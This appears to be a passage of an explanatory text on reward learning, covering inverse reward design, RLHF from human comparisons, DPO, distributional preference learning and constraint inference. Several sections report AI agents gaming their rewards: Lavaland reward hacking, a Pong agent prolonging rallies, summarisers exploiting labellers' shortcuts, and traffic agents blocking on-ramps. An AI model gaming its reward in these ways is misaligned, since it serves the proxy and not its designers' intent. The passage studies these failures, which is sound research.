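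This is the posterior that maximum-entropy IRL would give after β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, then runs IRL as if a person had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

An imaginary courier trip has 5.76 steps and 0.24 grass cells. One such trip makes a grass weight of −2 about 4.6 times as likely as a weight of 0, and ten such trips make it about four million times as likely.

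### Planning for the worst case

Once the robot has a posterior, it still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the courier knows the step weight and considers the three wet-floor weights equally likely. In the deployment yard its two routes have these returns:

| Route | Wet floor −10 | Wet floor 0 | Wet floor +10 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (two wet cells) | −24 | −4 | +16 | −4 | −24 |
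| D (dry) | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

As with Bayesian IRL, a robot that maximises the mean return ignores its uncertainty and takes route C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weight vectors wᵢ from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst return is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

This rule picks D, which is right because the true weight is −10. But the courier chose D because it was uncertain about the weight of water, not because it had learned that water is harmful. It would have made the same choice if wet cells had been worth +10, and would have lost 24 points by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

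The robot can take the worst case once over the whole trajectory, as in the formula above, or separately at each step. Suppose a yard contains water and gravel, neither of which appeared in training, and the robot has drawn only two weight vectors. One assigns −3 to water and +3 to gravel, and the other reverses the values. A four-step route crosses one cell of each surface. Over the whole trajectory, the two surfaces cancel out, so the route returns −4 under both vectors and beats a dry route that returns −8. A planner that takes the minimum at each step counts water and gravel as −3 each, so it scores the same route at −10 and chooses the dry one.

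Minimising at each step is more pessimistic, since no single reward function in the sample penalises both surfaces. However, it worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect the reason is their imperfect posterior samples. A planner that minimises over whole trajectories needs a single sampled reward that penalises every unfamiliar surface, while one that minimises at each step can use a different sample for each.

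Worst-case planning also needs a *reference point*, because its choice depends on where the zero of the reward lies. If we measure both routes relative to C, route C scores 0 under all three weights, while D scores +16, −4 and −24. The worst case for D is now −24, so the courier walks through the water, even though the yard and the posterior haven't changed. Planning on the mean doesn't have this problem, because shifting every route by the same amount doesn't change the difference between their means.

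Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Setting the reward of the initial state to zero encourages the robot to stay put when it is very uncertain. Setting the reward of the average feature counts from training to zero encourages it to do what it would have done in training. The third option uses the normalising constant from maximum-entropy IRL to compare each trajectory with the others available under the same reward. The training counts worked best in their tests, perhaps because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps to allow a similar trajectory. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

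Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning for the worst case can be overly conservative. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot has much less to lose from an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α.

CVaR, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average return over the worst cases, for example the worst 5% when α = 0.95. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much risk the task allows. With α = 0.95, the courier's route C has a mean of −4 and a CVaR of −24, so it scores −24 + 20λ. Route D scores −8, so the courier takes route C, through the water, only when λ is above 0.8.

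This makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to choose λ, and the right choice depends on how bad the unknown thing could be. If demonstrations are available, Brown and colleagues can also measure returns relative to the demonstrator's policy, which gives the planner a natural reference point.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid called *Lavaland*, which has four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass where possible and never enter lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that combined risk-averse planning with IRD under each approximation.

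In the *side-effect* version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. As with the courier's wet cells, the robot behaved the same way in training whatever weight the reward gave to lava.

The *reward-hacking* version had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. In training both sensors identified the terrain correctly, so a reward could rely on either of them. At test, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot would head for the lava if its proxy relied on the sensor that read lava as a target. An IRD robot assigns equal probability to rewards based on either sensor, and worst-case planning leads it to a target that both sensors identify as a target.

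Both versions are easier than most real problems, because they provide features that already separate the dangerous terrain from the rest. In a harder pair of tests, the robot saw only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. No feature stood for lava, and the simulated designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The designer wanted to give +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and could turn this into a proxy in two ways:

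- With *raw observations*, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three known terrains predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers.
- With *classifier features*, a classifier first labelled each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the proxy put weights on these labels.

IRD reduced the share of runs that entered lava in the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, and it helped with raw observations too. Lava cells had combinations of numbers that didn't occur in the training terrain. Rewards that matched throughout training could therefore differ sharply on lava, so worst-case planning avoided it.

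Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier had to assign each lava cell a label, and a map with several lava cells had a fair chance of containing one that looked like a target. IRD also had a harder inference to make because its candidate rewards were linear, while the behaviour it had to explain came from planning on the labels, which are a nonlinear function of the observations.

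No human designer took part in these experiments, and in the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, the researchers drew the proxies at random. The results show that IRD combined with cautious planning can keep a robot away from terrain its training did not cover, but the experiments did not test whether people write rewards the way the model assumes.

### One proxy for each environment

A designer often has several training environments and needs one reward that works in all of them. A change that fixes one environment may break another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then combine them:

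P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ).

Each factor is the IRD likelihood for one environment. Multiplying them assumes that the designer's choices in different environments are independent given the true reward.

The proxies don't have to agree. The courier's designer might write a grass weight of −2 and a wet-cell weight of 0 for a dry yard, then a grass weight of 0 and a wet-cell weight of −5 for a yard without grass. Averaging these weights would halve both penalties for no good reason. IRD uses only the behaviour each proxy produces in its own yard, so the zeros don't weaken the penalties.

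Ratner and colleagues tested this on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds. In another, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Each participant wrote both a single reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each one.

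Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The combined rewards also had 69.8% less *regret* in new environments, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible true return. Some of this reduction could have come from the IRD inference rather than from dividing up the work, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single rewards. This reduced their regret in the grid worlds, which is some evidence that IRD helps with rewards written by people. Writing separate rewards still led to significantly lower regret in both studies.

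They then varied the grid-world problems in three further studies with 80 participants each. On average, separate rewards took 25.7% less time and had 43.6% less regret, but the advantage varied with the problem and was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The two approaches did about equally well with two features per environment, where the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, where the designer had to consider everything at once anyway. Separate rewards saved time with five environments but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

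Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired trajectory and asked for weights that would reproduce it. This gave the researchers a true reward against which to measure regret, but it meant the studies did not test what happens when designers don't know, or forget, what they want. The studies also did not test worst-case planning, because the robot planned on the posterior mean.

### Choosing among proxies

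Even a perfect designer reveals little about the true reward by writing the best proxy for one environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of Alice, who is designing an assistant that books flights. She dislikes layovers and overnight flights. In training, the assistant chooses a $7 nonstop daytime flight, as she wants, so she stops adjusting its reward. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later books one. IRD can infer from her reward that the $7 flight was the best, but not how she would have ranked the others.

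Active IRD is an indirect way to ask for this ranking. The system offers Alice a small set of proxies, called a *query*, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. One query contains two rewards that ignore layovers. One would book an overnight flight for $6 and the other a daytime flight for $8. Alice would rather have the $7 flight than either of these, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. Small queries also make the likelihood easier to compute, since the normalising constant is a sum over only the proxies in the query.

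The system chooses queries by *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. A query can consist of a few complete reward functions, or it can fix most of the weights and let the designer adjust one or a few with sliders.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated a flight-booking task and a 10 × 10 navigation task, each with 20 features. The system learned in one training environment, and they measured its regret in 100 others. Full IRD, in which the designer picks from the whole space of proxies, had lower regret at first than small queries. Small queries, even randomly chosen ones, did better after as few as five, because in full IRD the designer was repeatedly asked which proxy was best, and the system had mostly learned the answer. Choosing the small queries for their information gain reduced regret further.

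Another experiment used a true reward that depended on products of features, while every query still asked about linear rewards. This worked because the inference uses the behaviour a proxy leads to, not its formula. However, when the inference allowed only linear true rewards, the posterior narrowed but the system still did badly in new environments. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner is close to the true reward, which may have been ruled out from the start.

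The simulated designer followed the Boltzmann formula, and the system knew its β. Mindermann and colleagues did not test their hypothesis that people are more accurate when choosing from a short list. They point out that active IRD cannot infer the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. For example, the system cannot learn the weight of water from any query in the courier's dry yard.

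### Choosing the environment

The remedy is to have the designer write a reward for a different environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes that environment. It keeps a posterior over the true reward and looks for the environment in which a new proxy reward would be most informative. After the designer writes the proxy, the robot updates its posterior, and the process repeats.

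The test was a simplified driving task in which a car had to move into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The reward had six features, such as speed, steering effort and distance to other vehicles. With simulated designers, environments chosen for their information gain led to lower regret than random environments or those with the most traffic nearby. In one case, a road with only two other cars exposed a reward that made the car crash. Choosing environments with heavy traffic would have missed this failure.

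He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. No true reward was available, so they counted violations of seven rules, including collisions and driving off the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments produced the fewest violations. Some proposed environments exposed behaviour that broke no rule but the experts disliked, such as narrowly missing another car.

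The robot can propose only environments that it can generate or look up, so the method doesn't help with hazards that no simulator or dataset contains. He and Dragan say that it works best when the pool of environments includes every scenario the robot will meet after deployment. A courier could discover that its designer had forgotten about water only if somebody had already put wet yards in the pool. But nobody would need to know in advance that water mattered for the reward, which is an advantage over writing a penalty by hand.

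### Where the model of the designer can fail

To use IRD, a robot must know the training environment. Suppose the courier wrongly believes that its designer tested the proxy in the deployment yard. There, a Boltzmann-rational robot with the proxy takes the wet route about 98% of the time. The courier would conclude that its designer had watched it walk through water and approved, and would treat the missing penalty as strong evidence that water is harmless. Real designers rarely keep a complete record of what they tested or had in mind.

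The true reward also has to be among the candidates. In the Lavaland papers' example, a robot that describes terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour probably has no linear reward that penalises lava and treats the other terrains correctly. The simulations of active IRD showed that a learner in this position can become confident in a wrong answer.

Designers' errors may not be independent. Five proxies that each multiply the odds of a grass penalty by 4.6 together multiply them by about 2,000 if the errors are independent, but the evidence is much weaker if the designer repeated one misjudgement in all five yards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic, biased errors among the things their model leaves out.

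Multiplying likelihoods can also go wrong when two sources contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine a person who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. One learner may be sure from her words that she prefers toast while another is sure from her behaviour that she prefers cake, in which case at least one of them has a wrong model of her. Every candidate reward is then very unlikely according to one source or the other, so the products are all tiny, and rescaling them is likely to produce a meaningless posterior.

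Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask IRD, searches for rewards that would explain behaviour in between what the two sources recommend, which gives the robot a broader posterior over rewards. A broader posterior makes the robot less likely to act on a confident mistake, but it is also less useful for deciding what to do. The researchers tested the method only in a toy environment.

A more basic objection is that some proxies fail even in the environment the designer wrote them for. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that IRD assumes the proxy leads to near-optimal behaviour, which is false in the reward-hacking benchmarks they use. In their driving example, a designer who wants traffic to flow rewards average speed, and the cars learn to block the on-ramps to a motorway. A designer who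 never watched the trained cars could easily write such a reward. IRD can allow for this by lowering β, but then the robot learns very little from the proxy.

### Attempts to scale it up

IRD's inference seems to have stayed limited to small problems. The driving task in He and Dragan's paper was more realistic than Lavaland, but each round still required solving a separate planning problem for every pair of sampled reward and candidate environment. They could solve these in large batches only because their simulator was differentiable, which lets a planner improve a trajectory by following gradients. They describe naively running reinforcement learning inside the inference loop as intractable, and leave open how to combine the two efficiently.

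Researchers have made more progress on planning with an uncertain reward. Brown and colleagues solve BROIL as a linear programme, which requires a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to continuous states and unknown transitions. The algorithm scores each sampled trajectory under many possible rewards and adjusts the policy to improve both its average return and its return under the rewards where it does worst. This takes more computation but no more experience in the environment. Javed and colleagues mention IRD as one possible source of the reward distribution, but their experiments use a distribution given in advance or one inferred from preferences between demonstrations.

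Worst-case planning also has a counterpart in language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes an existing rule that gives each answer the lowest score it gets from a group of reward models. The group represents uncertainty about the reward, but that uncertainty comes from human comparisons and is not inferred from a written proxy and the environment it was meant for.

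Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do start from a written reward, and they use neural networks. They keep the proxy and add a learned correction to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The system learns the correction g by repeatedly training a policy on the current reward and collecting preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a safe reference policy. Training keeps g close to zero for pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high somewhere.

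On the benchmarks, this method matched or beat every alternative tested and needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The preferences came from a simulated person who followed the Bradley–Terry model. The method does not produce a posterior over true rewards, so a robot using it has no measure of its own uncertainty when it meets something new.

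## Learning a reward from human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor describe in a reward function. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgements to train a reward model, then trained agents to score well on it. This was an early form of the RLHF that developers now use on language models.

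### Fitting a reward model

The system of Christiano and colleagues has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The system cuts short segments from these trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The person picks the better segment, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them.
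4. The system fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the new policy produces the next trajectories.

The reward model gives each step a number r̂, and R̂(ξ) is the sum of these numbers over a segment ξ. The Bradley–Terry model connects them to people's answers. It is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β absorbed into the reward:

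P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = exp(R̂(ξ₁)) / (exp(R̂(ξ₁)) + exp(R̂(ξ₂))) = logistic(R̂(ξ₁) − R̂(ξ₂)).

Here ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ means that the person prefers ξ₁, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The system chooses r̂ to minimise

loss(r̂) = −Σ log logistic(R̂(ξ_w) − R̂(ξ_l)).

The sum has one term per comparison, where ξ_w is the segment the person preferred and ξ_l is the other one. The person's answer adds 0.13 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.88, and 2.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.12. A tie counts as half a preference in each direction.

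Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this loss constrains only the differences between rewards. Comparisons therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, so worst-case planning needs a reference point from another source.

### What one comparison tells the courier

The courier's proxy gave wet cells a weight of 0, and demonstrations in the dry training yard did not determine that weight. Suppose a person compares routes C and D in the deployment yard and prefers D. With a known step weight of −1 and a wet-floor weight of h, route C returns −4 + 2h and route D returns −8. If the person never makes mistakes, preferring D means that −8 > −4 + 2h, so h < −2. This one comparison shows that wet floor is bad and rules out the proxy's weight of 0.

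The choice of D doesn't show how negative h is. The Bradley–Terry model gives D a 0.88 probability of being chosen if h is −3 and more than 0.99 if h is −5 or −10, so this answer hardly distinguishes −5 from −10. If D wins every time, no finite weight fits best, as with demonstrations that never include a lapse.

Comparing other pairs of routes can narrow down h. Someone with the courier's true reward prefers a dry route of 22 steps to route C, but prefers C to a dry route of 26 steps. These two answers place h between −11 and −9, the same range a teacher could convey by demonstrating in two well-chosen yards. Comparisons require no demonstrations, but someone does have to see a wet route.

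### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. They also removed cues such as an episode ending when the robot falls over, because they would have told the agent something about its task. Contractors read one or two sentences of instructions and then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

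On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Training on the Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results varied. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. The results with human feedback are less certain than they look, because each comes from a single training run and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

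The researchers also taught a robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. Labelling was generally cheap. For an Atari game, they estimated about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues modified the plain Bradley–Terry model to allow for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the courier's true reward, D beats C by 16, so the plain model gives a choice of C a probability of about one in nine million, and a single mistaken answer would distort the fit badly. With the modification, the probability of choosing C is about 5%, and the learner can treat that choice as a mistake.

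Another modification was to train several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. It was less successful, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Collecting new comparisons during training was important. When the researchers gathered all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that the early clips did not cover. In an early example of overoptimising a reward model, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

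Comparisons can also supplement demonstrations. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people first demonstrate the task and then provide comparisons while the agent trains.

### The move to language models

For a language model, the trajectory is an answer y to a prompt x, and people compare two answers to the same prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to make a model continue text in a positive or descriptive style (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). For summarisation they used 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers rated the summaries very highly, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb, which the models had learned to exploit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) continued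 this work with summaries of Reddit posts.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from single tasks to general requests. To build their InstructGPT models, they first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together, so they processed each ranking as a unit.

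In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy π to maximise the average of

r̂(x, y) − c log(π(y | x) / π_before(y | x)),

where π_before is again the earlier model and c the strength of the drift penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answers on which people trained the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

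The labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from some labellers and tested them on comparisons from others. The models predicted 69.6% of the new labellers' choices and 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they were trained on, so they had learned more than a few individuals' habits. But both groups came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group of people rather than to human values in general. The labellers were also guessing what the people who wrote the prompts had wanted.

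The instructions to labellers introduced another gap. When a request was potentially harmful, labellers put helpfulness first in the training data. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and Ouyang and colleagues say these were the priorities they really cared about as designers. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons based on somewhat different priorities from the ones its designers had in mind.

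### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the ideal result of RLHF with a drift penalty, the formula that Beigi and colleagues used to recover a reward from a trained model. Solving that formula for the reward gives

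R(x, y) = c log(π(y | x) / π_before(y | x)) + c log Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and c log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the two language models:

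loss(π) = −Σ log logistic(c log(π(y_w | x) / π_before(y_w | x)) − c log(π(y_l | x) / π_before(y_l | x))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy by minimising this loss. The policy defines an implicit reward, c log(π/π_before), which is high for answers that training has made more likely. Suppose c = 1 and training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 20% and lowers that of another from 10% to 5%. Their implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, so the model predicts that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time.

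Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward the Bradley–Terry model allows, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither people's choices nor the best policy. DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about people as RLHF and still infers an objective, but developers no longer have a separate reward model to inspect or reuse. Basic DPO also uses a fixed set of comparisons, without the new ones that kept the Pong agent pursuing the intended goal.

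The experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the reference summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF's. When human judges compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

### When labellers disagree or lack information

A reward model gives each answer one score, but the people who label the answers may have different goals or know different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the labeller's identity, a fact that only some labellers know, or the instructions the labeller was following.

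In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of the customers who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on this feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the students who depend on that information.

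Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a labeller prefers an option to one of the others. The term comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that real data are sparse and reward models must generalise across prompts, so the match is only approximate in practice.

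Suppose 40% of the people who label the courier's routes know that water does damage, while the other 60% think wet cells are harmless. Each person always picks the route they think is better. Route E is a dry route of ten steps.

| Route | Return according to the 60% | Return according to the 40% | Average return | Borda count, C and D only | Borda count with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −4 | −24 | −12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
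| D | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| E | −10 | −10 | −10 | – | 0.2 |

With only C and D to compare, the reward model learns to score C above D, although D has the higher average return. More labels from the same population would not correct this, because the answers record which route each person prefers but not by how much. If the informed labellers had a wet-floor weight of −3 instead of −10, they would still choose D, but C would have the higher average, at −6.4. The same data are therefore consistent with either ranking of the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

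Adding route E reverses the ranking of C and D, even though everyone thinks E is worse than D. C still beats both D and E by 60% to 40%, but D gains more from its unanimous win over E. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda counts are known to sometimes fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head to head. Here the count happens to favour the right route, but the result depended on which routes the designer included.

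The labellers also have a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely say they prefer E to D, D's Borda count falls to 0.4 and C wins again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking still generally matches the average when disagreement affects every option in the same random way, as careless mistakes might. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adds that if all groups agree on how to rank a pair of trajectories, the fitted reward ranks that pair correctly in the limit of unlimited data. A rule that everyone applies, such as a safety constraint, can therefore still be learned from the groups' mixed labels.

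Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and fits them with

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another learns a probability for each score on a fixed list. A wide range indicates that hidden context matters for that option. Unlike the uncertainty in a Bayesian posterior, this spread need not shrink as more data come in.

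They tested the idea on comparisons from Anthropic, which had asked people to pick the more helpful answer in half of them and the less harmful answer in the other half. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The distributional rows in this table use the version with a fixed list of scores.

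| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with labellers about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model does better than the standard one only when it judges each answer by the low end of its range of scores, and does worse on mean scores. Judging by the low end penalises an answer that scores badly under any substantial part of the evidence, as worst-case planning does in IRD. The model did still detect the mixture of instructions. The answers themselves explained 0.41 of the variation in scores for the combined labels, compared with 0.63 for helpfulness alone and 0.53 for harmlessness alone.

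Developers who know which instructions produced each label can train separate models for helpfulness and harm. If they know who gave each label, they can also learn a reward for each labeller. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each labeller as a weighted mixture of them. The method then needs only a few comparisons from a new person, because it only has to learn that person's weights.

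Asking people to pick a single winner can create some of the disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts, each labeled by three people. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. The source of answers that ranked first changed depending on whether the paper counted only the winning answers or every answer with majority support.

### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

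Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward for language models. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it. Developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. For tasks without a single correct answer, many use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that the reward then depends heavily on how well that model judges. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training with verifiable or rubric-based rewards as standard.

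A language model can also supply the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using written principles, for example by judging which is less harmful. According to the Stanford CS 224R slides, this is appealing because critique is easier than generation. Researchers have also done the reverse, extracting written principles from preference data.

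In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports one of the larger moves away from human comparisons. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has dropped reward models that output only a score and need extensive human labelling to train. Instead, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The company says this requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

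NVIDIA's developers still use human preferences more directly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a separate RLHF stage alongside training with verifiable rewards. The data for this stage include two collections of human preferences and a set of synthetic safety examples. A reward model that reasons in text compares every pair of answers the policy gives to a prompt. The developers ran this stage only in the mode where the policy reasons before answering. Including the other mode slightly improved some benchmark results but made the policy noticeably worse at following instructions, and later training could not fully reverse the decline.

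NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on many kinds of task, including chat and safety, in one stage with verifiable rewards. Preferences and written rules had also shaped the example answers on which NVIDIA first trained the model. For the chat examples, NVIDIA used a reward model to choose the best of several candidate answers. The safety examples followed a written policy for each prompt.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes reward models trained on preferences as broadly applicable but potentially opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes a program can check. Liu and colleagues add that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, become less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A rubric is easier to read, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that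 it is still a proxy for what its designers want. Someone has to think of each criterion, just as the courier's designer had to think of water, whereas a person comparing two answers can object to something nobody had thought to list.

It is hard to say how much of a current model's objective comes from human comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

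## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) observes that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first part is often easy to encode. In many tasks, the designer has trouble only with the list of things to avoid. The courier's proxy reward is an example, since its penalties for steps and grass are right and it omits only water. Constraint inference takes such a reward as known and uses demonstrations to infer what the demonstrator avoids.

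### What a rejected shortcut reveals

Suppose a person steers the courier along route D in the deployment yard. Under the known reward, route D scores −8 and route C scores −4. Someone who cared only about that reward would have taken C, so something on C is probably off limits.

The demonstration doesn't show which cells are forbidden. Route C enters four cells. If it shares only its start and destination with the demonstrated route, three of those cells could be forbidden, two wet and one dry. There are eight ways to mark three cells as allowed or forbidden, and the demonstration rules out only the one in which all three are allowed.

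Other deliveries can narrow this down. If another demonstrator crosses the dry cell, that cell must be allowed, which leaves three possibilities: the first wet cell is forbidden, the second is, or both are. To tell these apart, the learner needs a delivery in which a better-scoring route crosses only one of the wet cells and the demonstrator still avoids that route.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It generates trajectories that score better than a demonstration and obey every known constraint, and assumes that each one enters at least one forbidden cell. It then looks for ways to mark cells as safe or forbidden that fit both the demonstrations and the generated trajectories. In a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, about 34 million markings are possible at the start. Four demonstrations reduce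 these to 256 by showing which cells are safe, and adding the generated trajectories leaves only three. More demonstrations would not have helped, because no choice of start and goal has a shorter path that crosses just one of the two cells still in doubt.

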